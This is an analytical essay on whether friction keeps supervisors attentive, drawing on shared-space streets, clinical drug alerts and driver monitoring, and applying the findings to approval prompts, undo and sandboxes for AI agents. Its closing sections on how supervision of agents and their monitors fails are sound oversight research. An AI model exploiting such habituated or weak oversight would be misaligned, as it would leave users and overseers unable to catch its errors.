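Crashes on a redesigned street may also fall because they are falling across the wider area. In London, designers removed railings and many signs from Kensington High Street but kept its signals and pavements. Crashes there fell by 49%, according to provisional figures. Over the same period, crashes fell by 37% across the whole borough, so about three-quarters of the street's improvement might have happened without the redesign. Most shared-space studies don't include a comparison like this.

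A Norwegian analysis that Edquist and Corben cite combined 24 sites and found 17% fewer crashes after the redesigns, with an uncertainty range from a 40% fall to a 14% rise. Only six of the sites were true shared spaces, and their results differed too much to combine. *Before-after safety analysis of a shared space implementation* (Orsini, Batista and colleagues, 2023) still found few before-and-after studies of safety.

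In a later scheme at Poynton in Cheshire, designers removed the signals, lanes and signs from a junction that carries 26,000 vehicles a day. The junction had one minor-injury accident in the next three years, compared with four to seven serious incidents in each of the three years before. Average speeds fell to around 20 mph, although the speed limit did not change. These results fit Monderman's theory, but the designers also rebuilt the whole junction, so the evidence has the same weakness as the Laweiplein's.

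### Removing one thing at a time

A better test of induced caution would remove the visible protection and leave the rest of the street unchanged. Wiltshire County Council came close when it left out the centre lines on 30 mph roads through villages. Hamilton-Baillie and Jones report that speeds mostly fell across 12 sites, and that collisions fell from 17 to 11 a year. If each figure is a single year's count, chance alone would produce a drop at least that large about one time in six. The change in speed is more persuasive because Edquist and Corben cite other research in which drivers sped up when clear centre or edge lines gave them better guidance.

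In three short British trials, engineers switched off the traffic signals at a junction without rebuilding anything. Vehicle delays and queues fell markedly, and pedestrians crossed somewhat faster. But at the two sites with surveys, 45% and 75% of pedestrians wanted the signals back. The trials were too short to measure crashes.

These results suggest that drivers probably slow down when a street looks less predictable. The effect on injuries is much less clear, and in some places slower driving was not enough. At another junction in Drachten, crashes were more frequent than expected after the redesign, so the speed limit was lowered from 50 to 30 km/h.

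### Who became careful

Supporters of shared space expected drivers to do most of the adjusting. In *Shared space*, Moody and Melia (2014) tested this at Elwick Square in Ashford, Kent. The square opened in 2008 and won several national awards. It has no kerbs, signals or marked lanes, and about 11,000 vehicles cross it each day.

Moody and Melia filmed 179 pedestrian crossings and found that pedestrians did most of the adjusting. In 56% of the crossings, pedestrians went around the edge of the square instead of through it. Pedestrians gave way first in 72% of conflicts with vehicles. At the informal crossings, where pedestrians expected some priority, drivers gave way first in only 37% of conflicts. Pedestrians ran in 17% of all crossings.

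The researchers also interviewed 144 pedestrians. Of the 124 who could compare the two layouts, 80% had felt safer in the old one. Among women, 91% reported worrying about sharing the space, compared with 58% of men. One parent no longer let a child walk to school alone, and some people said they knew others who avoided the square.

These pedestrians make the crash figures harder to interpret, because a street will record fewer injuries if the people most likely to be hurt stop using it. In *Shared Space: Safe or Dangerous?*, Methorst and colleagues (2007) accepted that recorded safety had improved at all the showcase sites they reviewed, but wrote that "the toll is paid by pedestrians and bicyclists".

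Ashford is one site, and its heavy traffic probably made it a hard case. Edquist and Corben describe British research on streets shared by pedestrians and buses, where people stopped walking in the middle of the street once traffic moving at about 20 mph exceeded 200 vehicles an hour. Elwick Square had more than 700. Drivers gave way more readily elsewhere in Britain when there were many pedestrians. The Norwegian transport research institute TØI (2016) concluded that shared space can work well with low speeds, a balance between groups of users and an even split in who gives way.

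Moody and Melia also criticised the British government's 2011 guidance, which drew on a study of ten sites. The study found slower traffic where streets had fewer markings and barriers, and the guidance presented this as an effect of removing them. But engineers may have been more willing to remove them where traffic was already slow. The study also reported that every pedestrian in Elwick Square followed their natural route. But its researchers observed only 30 movements there, and they drew the "natural" routes after seeing where people walked.

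British advocates had also left out part of the Dutch approach. The towns with the first shared spaces gave cyclists and pedestrians many separate routes, so they depended less on negotiating with drivers.

### People who could not negotiate

Blind pedestrians can't rely on eye contact with drivers, and many shared spaces lack the kerb they use to tell where the pavement ends. Deaf people may not hear a car behind them. Young children rely on rules for crossing because they cannot yet judge speed and distance well. Older people may be too slow to get out of the way.

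The British charity Guide Dogs campaigned against shared streets with the support of more than 30 other disability organisations. According to Global Cycling Network's *Anarchy, utopia, and failure*, most blind people found the ambiguity frightening and dangerous. In 2015 Lord Holmes, a member of the House of Lords and a fierce critic of shared space, published a survey in which 63% of respondents reported a negative experience of it and 35% said they avoided it. The survey may have attracted people who shared his view, so the figures are a poor guide to general opinion, but they do show that many people had lost the use of some streets.

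In July 2018 the British government told local authorities to halt new shared-space schemes. The transport minister Nusrat Ghani said the schemes "just don't work" for blind and partially sighted people. The Chartered Institution of Highways and Transportation, a British professional body, has suggested dropping the term "shared space" and distinguishing three kinds of street, one of which gives pedestrians priority. Designers in New Zealand worked with disability organisations to keep a strip beside the buildings free of vehicles and obstacles, which gives people a safe route whether or not drivers are paying attention.

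### How long caution lasts

Casualties fell after Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967, but only for about a year. Fear may explain only part of the drop, because the government also lowered speed limits for the changeover and ran a large publicity campaign.

Swedish drivers also needed less caution as they got used to driving on the right. A shared junction is meant to stay uncertain, so caution could last longer there. But Edquist and Corben note that drivers and pedestrians who know a railway crossing well are less likely to look for trains, although the trains remain just as dangerous.

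The Torenstraat junction is a warning about short follow-ups. Hamilton-Baillie and Jones reported only four accidents, none with injuries, in the two years after a junction in Drachten lost its signals. Their figures match the Torenstraat records for 1999 and 2000, which continue to 2006:

| Period | Crashes a year |
|---|---|
| 1994–1997, before the redesign | 5.0 |
| 1999–2000 | 2.0 |
| 2001–2006 | 5.5 |

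The early improvement disappeared, as it would if drivers had grown used to the junction. More traffic could also explain the rise, and with only one junction, some of the rise could be chance. The Laweiplein had no such rebound in the records up to 2006, perhaps because a roundabout forces drivers to slow down even when they know it well.

NHL-Kenniscentrum Shared Space's *De opbrengsten van 15 jaar Shared Space* (2013) reviewed 15 years of the design in Drachten's municipality. It could not demonstrate an improvement in safety, although it reported an impression of greater attention and fewer, less serious accidents. Moody and Melia suggest that drivers may be uneasy partly because shared spaces are rare. If shared spaces became common, the unease could fade and collisions could rise.

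### Would it work for an agent?

Shared space has the best chance of working when drivers can see the danger and respond in time, and when everyone on the street can take part in negotiating who goes first. None of these conditions would hold for a user who reads only a summary of an agent's work.

A driver who sees a child beside a fountain knows what could go wrong and where to look. An agent's message that reads "Invoices sent to 14 clients" gives the user no such clue, even if the agent sent Hadley's invoice to Harlow. Removing the undo button or the sandbox would put the user at more risk without making the mistake easier to see. A user who felt vaguely nervous might check the wrong things or refuse harmless work.

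The summary also arrives too late, because the user cannot take back the emails once they are sent. Drivers in a shared space have time to respond because they are travelling slowly. The closest equivalent for an agent is to hold each email until the user has checked the recipient, which adds a safeguard instead of removing one.

Finally, the clients cannot take part. A pedestrian in Ashford could at least see the traffic and walk around the square, but a client may not know that an agent is handling their invoice. The New Zealand approach suits clients better because it does not rely on someone else's caution. For example, the software could refuse to send an invoice if its client number differs from the one in the recipient's record.

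A user who reviews changes to their own files before the agent makes them permanent comes much closer to meeting the conditions. They can see the changes and reject them, and nobody else bears the risk. But a checkpoint can easily reverse mistakes in those files, so making the user nervous has little benefit.

Users would also have to become much more careful to make up for the removal of a working safeguard. Suppose undo reverses 80% of the harm from an agent's file mistakes. Without it, each mistake does five times as much harm on average, so users would have to prevent 80% of the mistakes they now let through just to break even. In the Consent Ledger study, the best interface cut approvals of dangerous requests by 56% by giving people better information about each request. Vague unease is unlikely to do better, and if it faded, as it may have done in Drachten, users would stop being more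 careful and still have no undo.

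## What clinical alerts show about repeated friction

At the Torenstraat junction, crashes fell for two years after the redesign, then returned to their old level. If the effect of friction in an agent's interface fades in the same way, a prompt that catches mistakes in its first week may catch few by its third month. Hospitals are a good place to check this because their software has interrupted doctors with safety warnings for more than two decades.

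### What happens when an alert appears

When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, software called clinical decision support checks the order against the patient's record for an allergy, a dose outside the usual range, or another drug that interacts badly with the new one. For example, the blood thinner warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole make bleeding much more likely when taken together. If a doctor orders one for a patient who already takes the other, a warning interrupts the order. The doctor can cancel the order, change it or carry on, and some systems ask those who carry on to pick a reason, such as "will monitor".

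Researchers usually count an alert as overridden when the doctor neither cancels nor changes the order. This misclassifies some sensible decisions. For example, a doctor who keeps both drugs after an interaction alert but orders extra blood tests is counted as overriding it, even if the alert recommended those tests.

Doctors override most drug safety alerts. The best-known range comes from *Overriding drug safety alerts in CPOE* (van der Sijs, 2006), a review of research up to 2004. (CPOE, or computerised physician order entry, is the ordering software.) With few exceptions, doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts, though they overrode only 27% of serious overdose alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, some older than the first review and some newer, and found a similar range of averages,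 from 46% to 96%. Even a "very severe" label does not guarantee that doctors will heed an alert. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors at a large teaching hospital overrode 88% of the 38,409 interaction alerts with that label between 2019 and 2021.

A newer review, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025), is more favourable to alerts. Almost all of its 69 studies reported better prescribing, and most of those that measured patient outcomes reported improvements. These results are compatible with high override rates, because doctors who override 90% of 1,000 alerts still change 100 orders.

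### Overriding for good reasons

A high override rate doesn't prove that doctors have stopped paying attention, because many alerts are irrelevant. Poly and colleagues include a study in which Nanji and colleagues had clinicians judge whether outpatient overrides between 2009 and 2011 were appropriate:

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% |
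| Dose for patients with weak kidneys | 78% | 12% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts about equally often. They were nearly always right to override the allergy alerts, often because the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction, but nearly always wrong to override the kidney alerts. The override rates alone would not have shown this difference.

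Whether an override is judged appropriate also depends on the reviewers. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined interaction alerts in American primary care over the same three years and found that 68% of the sampled overrides were appropriate, compared with 12% in the table. Its sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode the most, who might have been expected to do worse, so the reviewers probably applied different standards.

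Overriding an alert seldom leads directly to harm. Van der Sijs cites three studies in which 2% to 6% of overrides preceded an adverse event. Two of them assessed whether the harm was preventable. One found preventable harm after 0.8% of overrides (one in 125), and the other found none. The greater danger may be indirect, since doctors who get used to dismissing bad alerts may dismiss a good one.

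### One useful alert in 50

The precision of medical alerts, meaning the share that deserve action, can be very low. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one interaction alert in 11 justified action before the patient's next regular visit. Among alerts that advised a change of dose, one in 50 did. In the other cases, the alert was irrelevant or the doctor had already dealt with the problem.

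If only one alert in 50 is useful, a doctor who dismisses every alert unread is right 98% of the time. Experience also reinforces this habit, because 49 of every 50 dismissals do no harm and the doctor may never connect the other one with what happened to the patient.

Dismissing every prompt can still be unwise, even if it is the right response 98% of the time. In the earlier invoice calculation, reading each email was worthwhile because a mistake took two hours to sort out. If it took only ten minutes, a user who caught four mistakes in five would spend 25 minutes reading 50 prompts for 30 seconds each and save only eight minutes, so it would be better to dismiss them all. Prompts with low precision are therefore tolerable only when a missed danger would do serious harm.

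### Too many alerts, or too many repeats?

"Alert fatigue" can refer to two problems. Doctors may receive more alerts than they can sort through, or they may get used to one particular alert. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the two in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. A typical clinician received about 1,000 drug alerts a year and more than 4,000 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening.

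Clinicians with more patients or visits were no more likely to ignore reminders. But each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% fall in the likelihood of accepting a reminder. About a quarter of reminders had already appeared to the same clinician for the same patient that year, and acceptance fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of these repeats.

A 30% fall per reminder is steep enough that sending more reminders could get fewer of them accepted. Suppose clinicians who see three reminders per visit accept 20% of them, which is close to the median in the study. Extending the 30% relationship in both directions gives these figures:

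| Reminders per visit | Share accepted | Number accepted per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.41 |
| 2 | 29% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 14% | 0.56 |
| 6 | 7% | 0.41 |

On these assumptions, clinicians would act on no more reminders when shown six per visit than when shown one. This pattern comes from what clinicians clicked, whereas Turan assumed that the simulated reviewer would get worse with volume. But it is only a correlation, because Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians and did not vary the number of reminders. Clinicians who saw more reminders may have been getting less useful ones.

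Clinicians who had overridden a drug alert once overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient. This may reflect good sense, since a doctor has little reason to reconsider a drug combination if the patient has been tolerating it.

Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found no sign of habituation to individual ones. Only one, a flu vaccine reminder, showed an early peak and then a decline, and patients who came in late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to settle the question, and these clinicians already saw so many messages that they may have been habituated before the new ones arrived.

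Longer records do show a slow decline in responses to alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a study of alerts that asked doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Van der Sijs cites another study in which the override rate rose from about 50% to 75% over five years. In the New York records, the number of reminders and the share that were repeats made a clearer difference to responses than the age of any one reminder.

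### Does graded friction keep working?

Some hospitals grade their alerts much like the ladder of friction for agents. The strongest alerts are hard stops. Doctors can override moderate warnings, and minor notices may not interrupt them at all.

In *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009) compared two academic medical centres that used the same service to detect drug interactions. Only one graded its alerts by severity. Across 71,350 alerts in a year, doctors complied with 29% at the centre that graded them and 10% at the other.

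Compliance with the most severe alerts was 100% at the graded site, where a hard stop left doctors no choice, and 34% at the other. The moderate alerts are a better test because doctors could override them. Compliance with those was 29% at the graded site and 10% at the other, even though doctors at the graded site had already seen thousands of them. But with only two hospitals, some other difference in staff or software could explain part of the gap.

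In 2015, Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston replaced its own graded alert system with a commercial one. The old system blocked doctors from ordering the most dangerous drug combinations and required a reason for overriding moderate alerts. In the new one, every interaction alert interrupted doctors, and they could dismiss a whole batch with a single click. Interaction alerts that interrupted doctors rose from about two to 11 per 100 orders, and the share doctors accepted fell from 31% to 6%.

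Many of the extra alerts concerned less important interactions, but acceptance also fell for the same pairs of drugs. For example, doctors' acceptance of alerts about combining the antidepressant citalopram with the stomach drug omeprazole fell from 30% to 9%. The new system also showed its alerts later, when the doctor had done most of the work and was about to sign the order, so the fall can't be attributed to the loss of grading alone.

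*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports a similar pattern within one hospital. Mandatory alerts intercepted 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54% and reminders 1%. The three levels covered different problems, so the figures don't isolate the effect of friction. But reminders made up 42% of all alerts and only about 1% of interceptions, so the hospital could have removed them all and lost few interceptions.

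### A hard stop that delayed treatment

Hard stops work even when clinicians aren't paying attention, but they can also block an order that a patient needs. Brian Strom and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals between August 2006 and February 2007, using a "nearly hard stop" for orders that combined warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. It blocked the second drug unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both.

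The university's review board at first refused to approve the trial because the stop seemed so obviously better that withholding it from the control group would be unethical. Clinicians dropped the order after 57% of the 194 alerts in the stop group, compared with 14% of the 148 alerts under the hospitals' usual practice. But after six months the board ended the trial because the stop had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs. None of them came to harm, according to Penn Medicine, the university's hospital group.

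Clinicians dropped 111 of the 194 orders, compared with about 26 expected at the control group's rate. The stop therefore prevented about 85 more drug combinations, or roughly 21 for each patient whose treatment it delayed. Judging whether that benefit justified the delays requires knowing how many of the 85 patients would have bled, but the trial mainly measured whether clinicians reordered the drug within ten minutes.

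The trial also provides little evidence about repeated friction. It produced 342 alerts for nearly 2,000 clinicians, so most of them never saw one. It shows that strong friction works when it is rare. If the stop had appeared every day, clinicians might have learned to certify by reflex or found a way around it.

### Removing alerts safely

If volume and irrelevance are the main problems, removing alerts should help hospitals. In March 2016, Brigham and Women's turned off the lowest tier of interaction alerts in its new system. The number of interaction alerts halved, and acceptance rose from 9.1% to 12.7% for the most severe alerts and from 6.9% to 9.2% for the moderate ones.

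The improvement was real but small, and doctors still overrode seven in eight of the most severe alerts. This is perhaps partly because they still saw allergy, dose and pregnancy warnings, so total drug alerts fell only from about 35 to 28 per 100 orders. Doctors who have stopped trusting a system may also be slow to notice that it has improved. The hospital counted clicks but didn't track whether fewer patients came to harm.

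Other hospitals have had similarly modest results. Ancker and colleagues cite one where removing irrelevant alerts cut the share of alerts that pharmacists overrode from 93% to 86%. At another, an urban medical centre, alerting doctors only to severe interactions cut the share of orders with any drug alert from 26% to 16%.

It is hard to choose which alerts to remove because junior doctors may learn from alerts that are useless to specialists. *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2008) found that switching off interaction alerts throughout a hospital was problematic for this reason, and because departments differed in how routinely they monitored patients on the drugs. In the New York records, nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as doctors to accept drug alerts, possibly because they had less training in pharmacology.

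Correcting badly timed alerts carries less risk. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a prompt that interrupted doctors, asking them to verify a patient's home medicines before the pharmacist had finished the preceding step. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), clinicians said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else.

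Removing a few well-chosen alerts can greatly reduce the total number. At the teaching hospital where doctors overrode 88% of very severe alerts, one combination of two kinds of blood thinner triggered half of those alerts. Pharmacists who reviewed the overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. Many of the unnecessary alerts occurred because the software compared prescriptions over too long a period and ignored the patient's test results.

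### Warnings on ordinary computers

Software warnings reach people who have less expertise than doctors and are usually busy with something else. In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt measured how often people clicked through security warnings in Chrome and Firefox during everyday browsing. Most people obeyed the malware and phishing warnings, but Chrome users clicked through most warnings about faulty certificates, which often result from a site owner's mistake rather than an attack. People evidently do not dismiss every warning by reflex, and a browser's more accurate warnings can remain effective.

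Anthony Vance, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues studied repetition more directly, using brain scans, eye tracking and a field experiment. People paid less attention to an identical warning each time they saw it, and their attention only partly recovered overnight. Over three weeks, people were more likely to keep heeding warnings whose appearance changed than warnings that always looked the same.

Changing a prompt's appearance is therefore a reasonable treatment for habituation, but it doesn't improve precision. If 49 prompts in 50 are needless, a new colour or layout makes the user read more needless prompts. Constantly changing the design may also make fake prompts harder to spot, because users have no familiar design to compare them with. Variation makes most sense for a few prompts that nearly always deserve a look.

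### Fewer prompts and fewer false alarms

Doctors' overrides of alerts can be reassuring because doctors know things about the patient that the software doesn't. Agent users, however, often know less than the software about what a command will do. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands, especially after many prompts. A vendor therefore can't assume that a 95% approval rate reflects the good judgement that reviewers found in doctors' responses to allergy alerts.

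An agent vendor can, however, treat the approval rate as a reason to investigate. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) advises hospital managers to monitor how often alerts lead to action, how long people take to respond and what happens afterwards, instead of relying on a single override rate. The vendor could have experts judge a random sample of approved prompts of each kind. Suppose users approve 98% of requests to rename files and 98% of requests to send files to new recipients. If the experts agree with nearly all the rename approvals, the vendor can drop that prompt. If they object to one in ten of the approvals to send files, that prompt needs better information or more friction.

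When dangerous actions are rare, a vendor can raise the share of prompts that are useful far more by reducing false alarms than by catching more dangers. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, and the software prompts the user about nine of the ten. If it also prompts about 5% of the harmless actions, the user sees about 509 prompts, and one in 56 is useful. Catching the tenth danger improves that only to one in 51. Prompting about 0.4% of the harmless actions instead of 5% leaves about 49 prompts, of which nearly one in five is useful.

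Repeated alerts are probably the easiest false alarms to remove. Yan's suggestion of allowing a known recipient would remove many of them, but for invoices the software should tie the approval to the client as well as the address. Otherwise, approving Harlow's address would also cover sending Hadley's invoice to Harlow.

Hard stops suit actions that almost nobody has a good reason to take. Payments to new suppliers are often legitimate, and delaying them can be costly, so a blocked user needs a quick way to get a second person's approval. The vendor should count both the bad payments the stop prevents and the legitimate ones it delays. The Philadelphia hospitals learned about their four delayed patients because they were running the stop as a trial and watching for side effects.

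## What driver monitoring shows about keeping a supervisor attentive

Unlike a doctor who receives a hospital alert while making a decision, a person who supervises automation may have nothing to decide for hours, yet must notice when something goes wrong. Drivers took on this job when carmakers began to sell partial driving automation, such as Tesla's Autopilot and Volvo's Pilot Assist. The car steers and controls its speed, but the driver remains responsible and must be ready to take over at any moment.

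Most of these cars monitor the driver and issue reminders because drivers' attention tends to drift. The results help show whether software can keep people attentive to automation that works nearly all the time.

### From a flashing light to a lockout

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) explain in *Finding windows of opportunity* that a car can only infer a driver's engagement from behaviour, such as where the driver's hands and eyes are.

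Some cars measure torque, the turning force on the steering wheel. The sensor detects movement but not grip, so it can miss the hands of a driver who is holding the wheel still and mistake a nudge from a knee for a hand. Other cars have touch sensors in the wheel, or a camera that tracks the driver's head or eyes. A camera comes closer to measuring attention, but it can't distinguish a driver who is judging the traffic from one who is looking at the road while thinking about something else.

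If the car doesn't detect the right behaviour, it reminds the driver and gradually makes the reminders harder to ignore. Mueller and colleagues describe four stages in the 2020 Tesla Model 3, which relied on torque:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A blue light flashes on the central display, with a message to turn the wheel slightly. There is no sound. |
| 2 | The light flashes faster, a red icon appears and the car sounds one short tone. |
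| 3 | The car sounds two short tones. |
| 4 | A continuous tone sounds, the car slows down and Autopilot locks the driver out for the rest of the trip. |

The silent first stage could last 15 seconds, in which a car at 60 mph travels about 400 metres.

Slowing the car reduces the force of a crash if the driver is ill or asleep, and puts pressure on a driver who is ignoring the reminders. The lockout is mainly a penalty. In a survey that Mueller and colleagues cite, regular users found the reminders only mildly annoying but disliked lockouts much more. Drivers therefore have a good reason to respond before a lockout, but not necessarily to watch the road between reminders.

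### Distraction over a month

In a study published in 2021, Ian Reagan of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and his colleagues lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist for four weeks. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that the drivers' likelihood of seeming disengaged had more than doubled by the end of the month. By then they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

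Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, analysed updated data from that group and added 19 new drivers in two more groups. Their main measure was the share of time drivers spent on distracting tasks that used their eyes and hands, such as handling a phone, eating or grooming:

| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Total time with Pilot Assist |
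|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (original group) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 2.6 hours |
| B | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 3.0 hours |
| C | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 25.9 hours |

At first, groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, perhaps because they didn't yet trust it. In the second fortnight, their distraction while using it more than tripled. This is consistent with growing complacency, but the data come from very little driving. Group B's figure of 24.7% is based on about 36 minutes.

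Group C provides far more data, and its drivers were distracted for about a third of their time with Pilot Assist from the beginning. They also had the newest software, which added warning tones and colours that became more urgent. We can't conclude that the new warnings failed, because group C also differed in recruitment and training. The researchers recruited frequent highway drivers for it and emphasised the system's benefits in their training, whereas the earlier groups' training emphasised its limits.

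Drivers also chose when to switch Pilot Assist on, and may have done so on easy stretches of road where eating would have seemed safe anyway. The road, rather than the automation, could therefore explain part of the extra distraction. But Mueller and colleagues cite evidence that drivers believe it is safer to do other things with such a system on than while driving manually, which is risk offsetting as well as complacency.

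### Learning the timing of reminders

Mueller and colleagues followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The drivers received 3,858 reminders over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, and 98% of the reminders did not escalate past the first stage.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
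| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

The drivers' behaviour around first-stage reminders suggests that they had not become much more attentive, even though the escalation and lockout figures indicated that they had. Between the first and last weeks, the share of time they spent with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. Time spent looking away from both the road and the display rose by nine points, as did time spent on activities unrelated to driving. They still took a little under three seconds to put a hand back on the wheel, but they took their hands off again about a second sooner once the reminder stopped.

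The drivers had learned how long they could look away before anything unpleasant happened. A safeguard can therefore change behaviour quickly and reliably without producing the behaviour its designers wanted. Shorter lapses may still be safer, because the risk of a crash grows the longer a driver looks away. But drivers who look away briefly every few minutes are still not supervising the car very well.

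The study can't show how much attention the reminders produced overall, because it had no group without reminders and the researchers examined only the reminders and the ten seconds before and after each one. The participants were also new to both the car and Autopilot.

The reminders had drawbacks even for drivers who were behaving properly. When researchers could see drivers' hands, at least one hand was on the wheel before 52% of first-stage reminders, so about half were false alarms by that measure. Drivers also looked at the road less during a first-stage reminder (56% of the time) than just before it (77%), mostly because they were looking at the display that showed the reminder.

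Four drivers accounted for all 16 lockouts, and one of them for 12. Three tried to switch Autopilot back on within about five minutes, perhaps because they hadn't understood the message. Lockouts became rarer each week, and Mueller and colleagues conclude from this that they deter serious misuse. That is plausible, though a driver can also avoid a lockout by learning to nudge the wheel in time.

### Better reminders on the test track

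If weak monitoring is the problem, stricter monitoring might solve it. In March 2024, IIHS set out its criteria for adequate monitoring. Within 10 seconds of a driver looking away or being unready to steer, the car should give two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a flashing light. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car should add a third kind of alert or begin an emergency slowdown within 20 seconds, and it should start slowing within 35 seconds at the latest. It should then call for help and lock the driver out of the automation for the rest of the trip.

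IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rated one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The best, Lexus's Teammate, gave two kinds of alert after four seconds and began slowing the car after 16. Seven systems did not give two kinds of alert in the first 15 seconds.

IIHS engineers tested the monitoring by covering the camera, hiding the driver's face and having drivers hold a foam block the size of a phone. None of the systems met every requirement. Ford's came close. It alerted the driver immediately when something blocked the camera or the driver's face, but it could not detect when the driver's hands were full. At least one system did well in each category, so carmakers could already build better safeguards. However, the ratings measure how a car responds to a test driver, and IIHS has not yet shown that owners of the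 better-rated cars pay more attention.

### What investigators found in crashes

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reviewed 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot was initially alleged to have been on. In 211 of them, the car hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Those 211 crashes killed 14 people, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

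For 109 of the 211 crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. It was visible for at least five seconds before impact in 59, and for at least ten seconds in 19. Among 135 incidents with records of the driver's response, 82% of drivers never braked or braked less than a second before the crash, although the drivers had met Tesla's criteria for staying engaged.

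These records leave out attentive drivers who braked in time, so they can't show how often Autopilot users look away. NHTSA also couldn't calculate a reliable crash rate, because Tesla mostly received data about crashes that had set off an airbag or a similar device. But the investigation shows that drivers could meet the monitor's requirements and still miss a hazard in plain view.

NHTSA called Tesla an outlier for combining weak monitoring with a system that drivers could use with few restrictions. It also criticised the name "Autopilot", which suggests that the driver is not in control, whereas competitors used words such as "assist". The name reassured drivers, much as "Safe mode" might reassure an agent's users.

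The National Transportation Safety Board found that inattention played a major part in several fatal crashes involving partial automation, as Reagan and colleagues note.

### The recall and the new rules

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States for a software update. The update enlarged the reminders to pay attention, tightened monitoring both just after drivers switched Autopilot on and near junctions with traffic controls, and suspended drivers from using Autopilot for a week if they were repeatedly inattentive. It also offered a simpler way to activate Autopilot, to make drivers less likely to turn off its automatic steering without noticing.

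By May 2024 NHTSA was investigating whether the remedy was enough, and its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Without mileage figures, we can't tell from these whether crashes became more or less common. Other findings point more directly to problems with the remedy. Testers who covered the cabin camera found no difference in when the warnings began. Drivers of recalled cars had to turn on the simpler activation method themselves and could switch it off again, even while driving. Tesla had also altered the sensitivity of the extra monitoring after activation, and NHTSA asked it to explain why.

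By January 2026 Tesla had updated 98.8% of the recalled cars, according to figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). A vendor can evidently deliver a software safeguard to almost every user, as Anthropic can when it improves its classifier. These figures don't measure whether the safeguard makes people more attentive.

Regulators elsewhere now expect driver assistance systems to include monitoring. UN Regulation 171, an international standard for approving these systems, requires them to check that the driver is engaged and to escalate their warnings. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates car safety, includes driver monitoring in its 2026 tests. Such rules can stop carmakers from leaving monitoring out, but they aren't evidence of how much it helps.

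### Eyes on the road, understanding and crashes

The evidence that monitoring gets drivers to look at the road is stronger than the evidence that it helps them understand what they see or reduces crashes. Improving one of these may not improve the next. Drivers respond to reminders within seconds, and an eye-tracking system can require them to look up. However, the torque-based reminders in the Tesla study did not stop drivers from looking away more often as the weeks passed.

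There is little evidence that monitoring improves understanding, and one experiment suggests that it may not. Mueller and colleagues cite a 2018 test-track study by Trent Victor and colleagues, in which 76 people supervised a car that drove itself very reliably until it failed to avoid an obstacle. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Yet 21 (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle, even though the researchers had explained the system's limits. They apparently expected the car to avoid it.

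People supervising an agent can easily make a similar mistake. A user might watch it attach Hadley's invoice to Harlow's email and assume the agent has a reason. Neither a reminder nor a webcam would detect that the user saw the error but didn't recognise it.

Nobody has shown that driver monitoring reduces crashes. The available studies mostly compare cars with and without partial automation, rather than cars with and without monitoring. IIHS found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Automotive Dive reports that BMWs with partial automation crashed as often as BMWs with only lane departure prevention. Nissans with it had lower crash rates on limited-access roads, but they may have differed from other Nissans in their equipment or owners.

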